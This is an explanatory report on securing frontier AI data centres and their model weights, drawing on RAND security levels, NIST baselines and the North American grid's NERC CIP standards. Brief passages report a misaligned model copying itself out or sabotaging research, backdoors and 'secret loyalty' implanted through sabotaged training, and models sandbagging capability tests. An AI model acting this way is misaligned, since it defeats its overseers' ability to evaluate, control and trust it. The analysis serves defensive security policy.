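# Security requirements for frontier AI data centres and their communication links

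## What is inside a frontier AI data centre and who might attack it

A frontier AI data centre is a building or campus whose processors train or run the most capable AI models. The processors are accelerators, chips specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, and a large site links tens of thousands of them so closely that they work as one machine. The most valuable thing this machine produces is the model weights, a very large file of numbers that holds what the model learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer.

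States and criminals may therefore want to break in to copy the weights, spoil a training run, stop the machines or use them. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened for comment in July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) wrote that the field still lacks established standards and guidelines for securing such sites.

### Four zones and what surrounds them

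Guo and Tomlinson take their map of the site from scientific supercomputing, where NIST already divides a system into four zones.

The computing zone holds the accelerators. Each has high-bandwidth memory stacked beside the processor, because ordinary memory can't supply a large model's data fast enough. Short, fast links join the accelerators within a rack, and a second network joins the racks. During training the chips constantly exchange partial results, so a large amount of data moves inside the zone.

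The storage zone holds raw training data, processed data and saved models. It ranges from fast disks inside the servers to cheap bulk storage that can reach exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes).

The access zone connects the site to the outside world. Administrators and users log in here, bulk data enters and leaves, and a gateway receives requests for the model and passes them to a suitable server. Guo and Tomlinson judge an AI site's access zone to be more exposed than a supercomputer's, because an AI site may serve the public, exchange data with outside systems and answer requests from other software, while a supercomputer serves a fairly small group of known scientists.

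Administrators configure, update, monitor and restart everything else from the management zone. Engineers often call the zone's separate systems and network the management plane. It connects to every server through a baseboard management controller, a small computer on the motherboard that runs independently of the server's operating system. The controller can install firmware (the built-in software that starts the hardware) and change how the server boots. An attacker who takes over the controller can bypass the server's own defences and install malicious firmware, which can survive a complete wipe of the disks.

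The NIST draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to a parallel effort. The computers that run pumps, chillers, switchgear, fire suppression and door locks are called operational technology (OT). An attacker can stop the cluster by stopping the cooling, without touching any AI software. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* quotes the complaint that "people aren't thinking about" OT.

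Attacks can also come through suppliers. In December 2022 attackers planted a malicious package called torchtriton among the components of PyTorch, a software framework widely used to train models. Staff, contractors and visiting engineers have access that outsiders lack. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) sorted 38 ways of stealing weights into nine categories and treated success in any one of them as a possible route to the whole model. It stressed that strong network security does not make up for weak physical security.

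### One model's path through the site

A model is trained on text, images and video, much of it scraped from the public web. This data passes through the access zone into storage, and software splits it into tokens, the short fragments that a model processes. Even at this stage, an attacker can interfere without entering the building by planting doctored documents where a developer will collect them.

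The next stage is training, in which the accelerators load a batch of tokens and the current weights, work out how to change each weight so that the model predicts better, share the changes across the network, and repeat. A run takes weeks or months. At this scale hardware fails every day, sometimes every hour, and one failed machine can halt the whole run. The system therefore regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model from which it can restart. A late checkpoint is nearly as useful to a thief as the finished weights, and a long run can leave many of them in storage. RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data as a separate attack route.

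The finished weights then spread to wherever people use them. RAND counted five environments that need protection: training, research on the trained model, the developer's internal use, the public service, and installations that other organisations run on their own premises. Weights can also be stored elsewhere. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working on the strictest level of protection, said in a 2025 talk, *Security*, that some weights were still on researchers' laptops.

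When a user sends a question, the gateway routes it to a server that already has the weights loaded, and the accelerators produce the answer token by token. Logs of questions and answers go to the management zone. Some of the model's value leaves the site in the answers, because a rival who collects enough of them can train a cheaper imitation, a technique known as distillation.

Operators can encrypt model weights on disk and on the network, but encrypting them during use is harder because accelerators compute on unencrypted numbers. Whenever a model trains or answers, its weights sit unencrypted in the memory beside the chips. The server around the chips may be able to read them too, unless the hardware supports confidential computing, which seals off a region of memory so that even the data centre's operator cannot read it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues,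 2026) calls for data to arrive encrypted, become readable only inside the accelerator, and leave encrypted again. It acknowledges that commercial chips fall short of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, the isolation still depends on the server's main processor, and the manufacturers' threat models exclude physical attacks. If nobody clears a shared accelerator's memory between jobs, the next customer may also find remnants of the last one's data.

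### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers sort these dangers by which of three properties they threaten. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, integrity means that only authorised people can alter it, and availability means that it works when its owners need it.

Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality and gives the thief the model without the cost of training it. RAND cited a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and an estimated cost of half a cent or less to process a thousand tokens with it. The thief pays only the running cost, and can also remove the developer's safety training. How often this happens is hard to know. RAND pointed to at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently, citing models from Meta and Mistral. The *International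 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew about had never become public.

A sabotaged training run is a failure of integrity. *AI Integrity* (2026) ranks such attacks by difficulty, from making the model worse, which is the easiest, to giving it a "secret loyalty", so that it covertly serves someone else's interests. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that waits for a trigger, falls between the two. For example, a military drone might perform normally in every test but fail to engage anything that carries the adversary's marker. Crude sabotage may be hard to notice too. Defective chips sometimes return wrong results without any error message, which Guo and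 Tomlinson list as a threat even when no attacker is present, and a careful saboteur's small errors could be mistaken for these faults.

A halted cluster is a failure of availability, the easiest of the three failures to notice. An attacker might cause it by cutting the cooling, disabling the management plane or flooding the gateway with requests that need a great deal of computation. The harm is mostly lost time. Thiergart argued that once AI systems do much of the research on their own successors, a delay of days, weeks or months could decide a race between countries, though she added that nobody knows how long a delay it would take. Her argument depends on a forecast of how quickly automated research would speed itself up.

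Protecting one of confidentiality, integrity and availability can harm another. At its highest security level, RAND would forbid engineers to plug an outside device into the isolated network even to repair a critical fault, which means accepting longer outages to keep the weights secret. RAND's 2024 work dealt only with theft, so a site could fully meet one of its levels and still have weak defences against sabotage. Thiergart and colleagues therefore set all three as joint objectives.

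### The attackers

RAND grades attacks by operational capacity, meaning the resources behind a single operation. It defines five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest operation each should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints both scales and extends them from model weights to research know-how. The figures are rough upper bounds.

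| Level | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget | What the matching Security Level means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, or untargeted mass attacks | One person with limited skill, several days | $1,000 | SL1 can likely stop them |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 can likely stop most |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | SL3 can likely stop them |
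| 4 | Leading state groups on a routine operation | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | SL4 can likely stop most |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top priority | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | SL5 could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most |

The wording is deliberately weaker at the last step because a fifth-level operation draws on expertise years ahead of public knowledge, and on infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. The money column also understates what states can do, because they reuse tools they have already paid for, so the next operation costs them much less than it would cost a newcomer.

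Insiders are hard to place on RAND's scale because a disgruntled researcher has little money and no criminal organisation behind them, but does have a valid login. RAND puts insiders at the third level because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against organised crime, though the measures only partly overlap. Seniority is a poor guide to insider risk. *AI Integrity* draws attention to junior researchers and engineers, who handle training data and weights directly but attract less notice than executives. It judges states the most likely to attempt sabotage, with fear of being caught as their main restraint.

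The AI system could also be an insider. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous agents working inside the site as insiders. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model that tries to copy itself out or sabotage research as a distinct kind of insider threat, though their first draft has no measures aimed specifically at it.

RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Thiergart informally estimated in May 2025, from conversations with leading developers, that most of them were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes her group as a project of company security leaders, officials, chip suppliers and engineers. The group wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

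The experts RAND consulted disagreed about the highest security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a fifth-level operation. Anyone who writes a rule for SL4 or SL5 takes a side in this dispute, with little public evidence to settle it.

### Controls, baselines, overlays and mandatory requirements

A control is a specific safeguard that someone can require and check. NIST keeps a large catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, and several AI proposals build on it. One control in the catalogue, dual authorisation, requires two authorised people to approve certain actions, and the organisation specifies which ones.

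A baseline is a standard set of controls from such a catalogue. An overlay adjusts or adds to a baseline for one kind of system, as NIST's own AI overlays do with the SP 800-53 controls. An outline that NIST (2026) published for predictive AI, such as software that forecasts machine breakdowns, assumes the organisation already has the moderate baseline in place and lists only what the AI adds. The SL5 draft is also an overlay. Thiergart and colleagues still let each organisation choose which operations need dual authorisation, but tell it to concentrate on those that involve protected models or the keys that guard them. For operations on weights, they also require at least one approver to hold the draft's highest clearance, which the catalogue does not.

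A standard is a published document that states requirements clearly enough for someone to judge a site against them. ETSI, a European standards body, published one for AI computing platforms in 2026. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) reports that it bans remote access to root-level accounts, which have unlimited rights over a machine. An inspector could test that directly. The measures that RAND lists under each Security Level are looser, and RAND offers them as a benchmark for security teams, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. Outsiders therefore have no agreed way to test a company's claim that it has reached SL3.

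None of these documents binds a private AI developer by itself. NIST states that organisations need not use its overlays, and its data centre draft is voluntary for anyone outside government. However, Mondaq's legal commentary *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that US procurement rules already require federal contractors to implement SP 800-53, and says the data centre guidance may enter procurement rules or contracts in the same way once NIST finishes it.

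A security requirement is fully mandatory when it has three parts: a legal duty, a check by someone other than the operator, and a penalty for failure. For dual authorisation, the law might forbid anyone from copying weights off the site without a second person's approval. An auditor would need access to the approval logs and permission to try to bypass the control. The penalty would have to cost the company more than it saves by skipping the second approval. Electricity companies in North America already have security rules with all three parts.

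## How the power grid's mandatory security standards work

The power grid's mandatory security standards are the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body. In the United States they have legal force because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certified NERC, under the Federal Power Act, to write reliability standards. A team drawn mostly from the industry drafts each standard, the industry votes on it, and FERC approves it or sends it back. NERC then enforces it under FERC's oversight, and FERC can also enforce it directly. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) estimates that about 1,673 US organisations must comply.

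CIP-002 determines which computer systems the other standards cover and how strictly. CIP-003 deals with management's responsibilities and contains most of the duties for the lowest tier of systems. CIP-004 to CIP-011 cover staff, network boundaries, physical access, software patches, incident response, recovery, configuration changes and sensitive information. CIP-012 covers the links between control centres, CIP-013 covers suppliers, and CIP-014 covers physical attacks on substations.

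### Listing and rating the systems

An owner first identifies the computer systems that run its control centres, power plants, substations and restoration equipment. Under the definition in NERC's glossary, a programmable device counts only if its loss, degradation or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the grid needs for reliable operation. Most office computers don't meet this test, but a controller that can shut down a turbine does. A controller for a coal conveyor probably doesn't if the plant keeps several hours of fuel beside the boilers, because the staff would have time to react. Having a backup doesn't exempt a device, because the glossary disregards redundancy.

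The 15-minute test suits a grid, where failures spread faster than people can respond, but it would be a poor test for secrets because a thief who copies a file may not disrupt anything that day.

The owner then compares each site with numerical criteria. The newest set is in NERC's *CIP-002-8*, which FERC approved in March 2026 but which cannot take effect before a companion package on virtual machines does. That package was expected to take effect about 24 months after approval, according to *Securing Tomorrow's Grid*, a 2025 summary of the proposals. The main changes in the new criteria concern control centres for transmission lines. The thresholds in the examples below already apply.

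For example, a control centre that balances supply and demand for an area with 4,000 megawatts (MW) of generation has high-impact systems, because the threshold is 3,000 MW. The systems of a centre that balances 2,000 MW would be medium impact, because the medium threshold is 1,500 MW. Only control centres can be high impact. Even the largest power plant cannot be, because one control centre can command many plants.

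Suppose a large power plant has three generating units of 600 MW each. Its total of 1,800 MW exceeds the 1,500 MW threshold for plants, but the criterion covers only shared systems that could, within 15 minutes, affect units adding up to at least 1,500 MW. A control network that serves all three units is medium, while a controller for a single unit is low. If the owner separates the controls so that no system reaches more than two units, or 1,200 MW, everything in the plant becomes low. The rule rewards separation, which limits the damage an intruder in one system can do. However, an attacker who breaks into all the separate systems can still shut down 1,800 MW.

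A substation linked to at least three others is rated medium impact if its lines total more than 3,000 points. Each line between 200 and 299 kilovolts counts for 700 points, and each line between 300 and 499 kilovolts counts for 1,300. A substation connected to three others by three 230-kilovolt lines therefore has 2,100 points and is rated low impact, unless grid planners have identified it as critical for other reasons. Two more 230-kilovolt lines would bring it to 3,500 points and make it medium impact. Any transmission equipment operating at 500 kilovolts or more is medium impact regardless of its points.

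The rating determines the duties, some of which appear in this table.

| Duty | Low (the substation) | Medium (the plant's shared controls) | High (the control centre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | List the sites that contain low systems | List each system | List each system |
| Entry to the equipment | Restrict by need | At least one access control if the system has outside network connections | Two different access controls where feasible |
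| Remote login by staff | Multi-factor authentication recommended | Multi-factor authentication required | Multi-factor authentication required |
| Security patches | No specific duty | Check for new ones every 35 days | Check for new ones every 35 days |
| Unauthorised configuration changes | No specific duty | No regular monitoring duty | Check every 35 days |
| Test of the incident response plan | Every 36 months | Every 15 months | Every 15 months |

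Low and medium differ much more than medium and high do, so most of the argument over the criteria is about the boundary between low and medium.

Some old equipment cannot meet every requirement. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), the standards' "technical feasibility" wording let owners seek exceptions when compliance would force them to retire or replace equipment early. NERC proposed to change that wording in its package of revised standards for virtual machines, and FERC asked whether the change would reduce transparency and oversight. FERC approved the eleven revised standards in March 2026.

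### Audits and penalties

At least once every 15 months, each owner has to review its ratings and have a senior manager or delegate approve them, even if the owner has nothing to list. It keeps the evidence for three years. FERC, NERC and six regional bodies audit owners, relying on the owners' documents to judge compliance.

The standards rely heavily on documentation. CIP-003-9, in force since April 2026, requires owners of low-impact sites to know when an equipment vendor is connected remotely and to be able to cut the connection. pv magazine's *Navigating the new NERC requirements for vendor remote access* (2026) reports that many solar and wind operators already controlled such access but couldn't prove it. Some couldn't tell whether a vendor was connected, which is a security problem as well as a documentation problem.

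NERC also defines in advance which of four severity levels each violation falls into. An owner with 100 or fewer high- and medium-impact systems gets the lowest level for rating up to five of them too low, and the highest for more than 15. A late review gets the lowest level if it is up to a month late and the highest if it is more than three months late. The severity level helps determine the fine, as does a separate rating of how much the requirement matters to the grid. The Federal Power Act allows fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, a limit that FERC raises with inflation.

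### Why NERC stopped letting owners decide what was critical

The numerical thresholds replaced a method that had worked badly. The first eight mandatory CIP standards, which FERC approved in January 2008, required each owner to identify its "critical assets" using a risk assessment method it chose itself. The second version removed a reference to "reasonable business judgment", according to NERC's version history, but the owner still made the assessment.

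NERC surveyed owners about the second half of 2008. Michael Assante, then its chief security officer, reported the results in an April 2009 letter to the industry, *Critical Cyber Asset Identification*. Only 31 percent of the separate organisations that replied had identified even one critical asset, and 23 percent had identified a critical computer system. The low totals didn't surprise Assante, because most small organisations on NERC's register own nothing of the highest priority. More worryingly, only 29 percent of power plant owners and operators had identified a critical asset, and fewer than 63 percent of transmission line owners had.

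Assante explained that engineers design a grid to survive the loss of its most important single component, so almost any plant or substation looks dispensable when considered alone. Random failures mostly come one at a time, but an intruder can attack many sites at once, and can operate equipment wrongly as well as switch it off. Assante also suspected that some owners had started with an empty list of critical assets and added to it, and suggested that they instead assume every asset was critical until they could show otherwise.

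Owners also had a financial incentive, which the letter didn't mention, to find no critical computer systems, because those that found none avoided most of the cost of the other standards. Jon Wellinghoff, then FERC's chairman, told Congress that the results were "of significant concern" and that, when FERC approved the standards, it had found that they left owners significant discretion. The survey can't show how many owners were wrong, because NERC had not yet checked their lists. But a regulator could hardly rely on lists that each company had drawn up by its own method.

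In January 2011 NERC's board adopted fixed thresholds, which NERC (2011) called "bright-line criteria", as part of version 4 of CIP-002. Version 4 never took effect, because version 5 superseded it first. Version 5, which FERC approved in November 2013, replaced the division into critical and non-critical assets with the present three tiers. Owners had to comply for systems in the high and medium tiers from July 2016, more than seven years after Assante's letter.

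Anyone who knows a plant's capacity or has a map of its lines can check most of the new ratings. The drawback is that the cut-offs are abrupt. A plant of 1,490 MW has far lighter requirements than one of 1,510 MW, although losing either would affect the grid in almost the same way. The criteria let planners correct some of these cases by designating a smaller plant as medium if their studies show that the grid needs it.

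### Many low-impact systems can add up to a large one

Most systems on the grid are low impact, and Assante's warning about simultaneous attacks applies especially to them. For example, ten solar farms of 200 MW each together produce 2,000 MW, more than the threshold for a large power plant, but each farm is low impact. If one company runs all ten from a single control centre, that centre is medium impact. The farms may also share a manufacturer that logs in to maintain the equipment and need not be registered with NERC. An attacker who takes over the manufacturer's access could reach all ten farms.

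NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026), a review of whether the standards still provide enough protection, found that most of the grid's operational technology now lies outside medium and high coverage, though it gives no percentage. The share inside was larger a decade ago and is still shrinking. New solar, wind and battery sites are often small, and perhaps nearly all new generation has some form of remote access. The review's risk scores rest largely on expert judgement, and NERC advises treating them as rough categories of high, medium and low.

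In 2026, FERC responded mainly by tightening the rules for the lowest tier. The newly approved CIP-003-11 requires owners of low-impact sites to authenticate remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious traffic. FERC estimated that a small owner would spend about $34,000 to comply, including paperwork.

Two members of the public, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, told FERC that the new duties were not enough. Haddad objected that they stop at detection, so an intruder could remain in the network after the owner noticed the attack. Ravnitzky wanted deadlines for responding, and network segmentation or equivalent measures to stop an intruder from moving between systems. FERC declined to add these conditions. It pointed out that owners must already have an incident response plan, and encouraged NERC to recommend response times in future guidance. The critics'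 main objection still holds, because neither a plan without a deadline nor guidance requires an owner to remove an intruder quickly.

The Roadmap goes further than the new rules by recommending a standard that requires multi-factor authentication for remote access to low-impact systems. It also recommends a study of encryption for links that run over public telephone networks, since CIP-012 protects only traffic between control centres. It lists risks from equipment the standards don't cover, such as car chargers and very large electricity users. In one scenario, attackers take over a data centre's cooling controls and force the site to drop its load. FERC has since ordered NERC to write reliability standards for data centres as electricity users.

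Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan* reports that NERC's audit priorities for 2027 include "aggregation of control", but auditors can enforce only the duties in the standards.

### How long a revision takes

The control-centre changes in CIP-002-8 began with a request in March 2016. According to the timeline in NERC's *CIP-002-8* (2024), the drafting team first put a text to a formal vote in September 2023. NERC's board adopted the final text in December 2024, and FERC approved it 15 months later. The revision will have taken twelve years if it takes effect in 2028.

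The standards changed only somewhat faster after a violent attack. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut power to roughly 42,000 customers. Within two weeks, FERC told NERC to study whether its physical security standard, CIP-014, was adequate. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIP-014-4 Approved* (2026), the drafting team formed in November 2023 and hoped to finish by the end of 2024, but it needed four drafts. NERC's board adopted the revised standard in June 2026, and FERC approved it that September. It takes effect in October 2028.

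FERC asked whether CIP-014 covered enough substations, whether its required risk assessment was specific enough, and whether every substation needed a minimum level of protection. NERC recommended changing only the risk assessment. It argued that a fixed minimum would not hold up against a sophisticated or coordinated attack, and favoured combining site protection with spare equipment and readiness to respond. Small substations therefore still have no minimum level of protection under CIP-014.

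Part of the delay comes from letting the industry draft and vote on its own rules, but this also gives NERC access to engineers who know the equipment and settles many objections early. Nobody protested to FERC against either CIP-002-8 or CIP-014-4. An AI regulator that copied the process would have to accept that a rule might arrive several generations of hardware late.

### The proposed 100-series for cloud systems

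The standards are most out of date on cloud computing. They protect identifiable devices inside a boundary that the owner controls. In a cloud, the provider owns the machines, moves work among them and serves many customers from the same equipment, so the utility often can't tell which device is doing a particular job. Tom Alrich, a blogger on the CIP standards, wrote in *Waist deep in the Big Muddy* that larger utilities can't monitor or operate the grid from the cloud without risking many violations.

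This can make security worse. Lew Folkerth, a member of the drafting team, said in a March 2026 presentation, *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services*, that some security software that runs on the owner's premises is becoming less capable and more expensive than the cloud versions. Folkerth also said that some smaller companies already run control centres for power plants in the cloud, and are growing past the 1,500 MW threshold for medium impact.

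The drafting team spent the first eight months of 2025 trying to fit cloud services into the existing standards, but gave up because this would have required too many changes. It now plans a parallel set, the 100-series, in which CIP-102 would correspond to CIP-002, CIP-103 to CIP-003 and so on, with CIP-116 for issues specific to the cloud. An owner would have to use the new set for any system with a cloud component, and could choose either set for each of its other systems.

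The new rules would state what an owner must achieve, such as limiting access to people who need it, and let the owner choose how. The owner would explain its methods in a security plan for the system, and auditors would check whether it had carried out the plan. The law firm Morgan Lewis sees advantages in this for new technology but also expects more uncertainty about what counts as compliance. Its April 2026 article, *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies*, warns that an owner may need evidence that only its cloud provider holds, so passing an audit could depend on the contract between them.

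The plan partly restores the discretion that caused trouble in 2009, when owners could declare that they had nothing to protect, but they would now use it to choose their controls. Whether that change is enough to avoid the same trouble depends on how precisely NERC words the objectives. Industry comments were mostly positive, but many commenters worried about keeping two sets of standards indefinitely, and some asked for field trials and more guidance on the security plans. HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026) reported in August that NERC had published drafts of four of the standards for informal comment and approved none. NERC aims to finish by the end of 2027.

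### Engineers can calculate what a loss would do

NERC can set thresholds in megawatts and kilovolts because engineers can calculate what happens when a grid loses one of its parts. They know where the lines run, how much each can carry and how generators behave. They use a power-flow model to calculate how electricity would redistribute after the loss of a plant or substation, and whether any remaining line would be overloaded. They then use a dynamic simulation to follow voltage and frequency through the seconds after the loss and see whether the grid stabilises or other equipment trips.

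NERC used such models to test the new threshold for transmission control centres, which CIP-002-8 sets at 6,000 points. According to FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026), NERC examined 22 organisations above and below the threshold under a range of power-flow scenarios. None affected the grid seriously enough to justify a medium rating. This suggests the threshold is cautious, since organisations above it receive a medium rating anyway.

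CIP-014 applies the same approach to individual substations. Owners of larger substations must periodically assess which ones are critical. From October 2028, they must use dynamic simulations and a documented method, and consider neighbouring substations, since one attack could damage two that are close together. In a 2023 study, NERC found that owners carried out these assessments inconsistently and sometimes with too little technical rigour, which it attributed to the vague wording of the old requirement.

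Engineers using these models still have to judge which losses to simulate, and a model that removes one substation at a time will miss an attack on several small ones. But they can express the result of each simulation in megawatts lost, lines overloaded or customers without power, and check the model against real outages. Nobody can yet run the equivalent calculation for stolen AI model weights, because the harm depends on what the thief later does with them.

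## Tying the strength of controls to the consequence of failure

People writing security rules for AI sites have no equivalent of the grid engineers' calculations, so they must rank the sites by something else. Existing standards and proposals use the harm a loss would cause, the attacker a site should withstand, the model's dangerous capabilities, or the site's size.

Three hypothetical sites show how much the choice matters. A developer is training an unreleased model on a 600 MW campus. The same developer runs the latest version of those weights for its own staff at a 40 MW site. A cloud company uses its 900 MW campus for ordinary work such as web shops, payrolls and hospital records. The ratings below assume that tests have shown the model to be dangerous and that a leading state badly wants it.

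| Basis of the tier | Training campus (600 MW) | Serving site (40 MW) | Cloud campus (900 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a loss | High | High | High |
| Attacker to withstand | SL5 | SL5 | SL3 |
| Model's capabilities | Top tier | Top tier | No AI tier |
| Electricity demand | Second | Third | First |
| Computing power used for AI | First | Second | Third |

### The harm a loss would cause

The US government rates its own systems by potential harm. Under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004), agencies separately rate the effects of losing confidentiality, integrity and availability. The rating is low if the effect on the organisation or on individuals would be "limited", moderate if it would be "serious", and high if it would be "severe or catastrophic", which includes any threat to life. Minor financial loss counts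 as limited, significant loss as serious and major loss as severe, but NIST gives no dollar figures.

One of NIST's examples is a power plant whose control system holds sensor readings and routine paperwork. The managers judge that outsiders could read the sensor data without doing harm, but that false or missing readings could be disastrous. They rate the paperwork low for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The system's rating for each property is the highest given to any of its information, so it starts at low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. The managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because an intruder could learn about the system's own settings and functions.

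A companion rule, FIPS 200, gives the whole system the highest of its three ratings. This "high-water mark" makes the plant's control system high impact. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* explains that the three properties depend on each other, so a breach of one usually affects the others. The overall rating determines which of three control baselines applies. According to cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map*, the low baseline has 149 controls and enhancements, the moderate one 287 and the high one 370.

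All three hypothetical sites are rated high-impact. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank IAPS, estimates that frontier weights embody investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so their theft from any site is a major loss. One hospital system whose failure could kill patients is enough to give the cloud campus a high rating. Under FIPS 199, password files, encryption keys and similar system information also need as much protection as the most sensitive user data, so the campus's shared management plane gets the same rating as the hospital system. The developer mainly needs to keep its weights secret and the cloud company mainly needs to keep its services running, but both start from the same 370 controls.

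The high-water mark can even weaken secrecy. The high baseline includes controls that keep a system running, such as a second site ready to take over after a failure, but a second site also creates another copy of the model weights to steal. Owners can remove such controls when they adapt the baseline to their system, which NIST calls tailoring. CNSSI 1253, the equivalent instruction for US national security systems, avoids the problem by keeping the three ratings separate. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the complete SL5 overlay on a framework that incorporates CNSSI 1253. They also have to add controls that the high baseline leaves out, including dual authorisation for sensitive commands and shielding against electromagnetic leaks.

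The owner rates its own system on a scale defined by adjectives, then tailors the controls itself. NERC gave up a similar arrangement after most power companies reported that they had no critical assets. A developer might argue that the theft of its weights would have only a limited effect on its operations, because it would still have the original copy. NIST's later guidance makes that argument harder to make by counting harm to other organisations and the nation, but the owner still estimates that harm.

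An owner can also lower a rating legitimately. If the cloud company moves the hospital work to separate machines with separate administrators, the rest of its campus may need only the moderate baseline.

### The attacker the site should withstand

RAND's Security Levels are based on the attacker rather than the consequence of failure. The same safeguards can give good protection against one attacker and almost none against another. RAND estimated that an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing vulnerability in a model's software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80 percent chance.

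The serving site and the training campus need the same security level because they hold the same weights, and a state will attack whichever is easier. IAPS points out that the weights run to terabytes, too much for anyone to memorise, which makes them easier to defend than ideas. But they fit on a few disks, so a thief needs to take only a few disks' worth of data from a 40 MW site to have the whole model. The cloud campus mostly attracts criminals, a threat that justifies SL3.

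RAND's scale does not determine which level a particular site needs. RAND described its extension of the scale to research know-how as descriptive, not prescriptive. Choosing a level requires judging who wants the model and how much they would spend to get it, and intelligence agencies hold the best evidence. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, has argued that AI companies would benefit from classified threat assessments, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). A company that makes the judgement alone can save money by assuming a weak attacker, and outsiders can seldom prove it wrong because successful state operations rarely become public.

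A company could also overstate the level it has reached. This became harder on 25 August 2026, when RAND published *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, which adapts 262 controls from SP 800-53 to protect weights against organised criminals and insiders. The controls address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible, and a developer can introduce them in stages over six to 12 months. An auditor can now check a claim of SL3 against this list, although no law requires a developer to follow it.

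The number of controls in a tier is a poor measure of how strict it is. RAND's list is shorter than NIST's high baseline because it concentrates on the theft of one asset, while NIST's baseline has to protect any kind of system against many kinds of failure.

### The model's dangerous capabilities

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy that links protections to what a model can do. For example, if tests show that a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the developer promises to strengthen security before continuing. An early version of Google's framework started with industry-standard controls, and its next level was roughly equivalent to RAND's SL3. Such frameworks require more protection when a model reaches certain capabilities, by an amount that depends on the attackers the developer must defend against.

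Thiergart and colleagues use a similar trigger in their SL5 draft, which applies to "covered models", meaning those that pass capability thresholds the developer sets for itself. They mainly have in mind a developer close to fully automating its own AI research.

Under this approach, the tier follows the weights to every site that holds a copy, so the serving site and the training campus have the same rating. The cloud campus has no AI tier, even if its failure would harm many patients. The approach is weak during training because, on the day before the decisive test, the training campus may have the same protection as any other data centre, although its current checkpoint is almost the same model as the one that fails the test a day later.

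The developer writes the thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the results. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from AI practice and industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" that nobody can measure. Most companies also used noncommittal phrases like "may consider" when they wrote about decisions such as pausing development. The scores measure written commitments, so a company's actual security could be better or worse than its score suggests.

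A developer can avoid a higher tier by testing late, testing without much effort or rewording the threshold when a model comes close to it. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker over time without a clear justification. Several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. A model may also distort the evidence by deliberately performing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

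California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A developer can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less or by making its promises vague. An effective rule would need someone other than the developer to set the thresholds and choose the tests.

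### The size of the site

Of the possible bases for setting controls, size is the easiest to check. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concludes that companies renting out computing power already have most of the information they need to measure how much a customer uses, and could probably tell whether the customer is training a model or running one for users. Without access to the customer's code and data, they usually can't tell what data the customer trained on or which tests it ran. Electricity demand is even easier to check because the utility meters it.

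The two measures of size rank the sites differently. The cloud campus has the largest electricity demand, but most of its machines do no AI work, so it comes last if a regulator counts only computing power used for AI. Although the serving site holds the same weights as the training campus, both measures rank it lower, and a 100 MW threshold would exempt it altogether.

Thresholds in computing power also become outdated quickly, as ones meant for a few exceptional training runs come to cover many. US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. Suppose that each accelerator needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, and does 10^15 useful operations per second. The training campus then has 300,000 accelerators and passes the threshold in about four days. Even the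 serving site, with 20,000 accelerators, could pass it in two months if the developer switched it to training.

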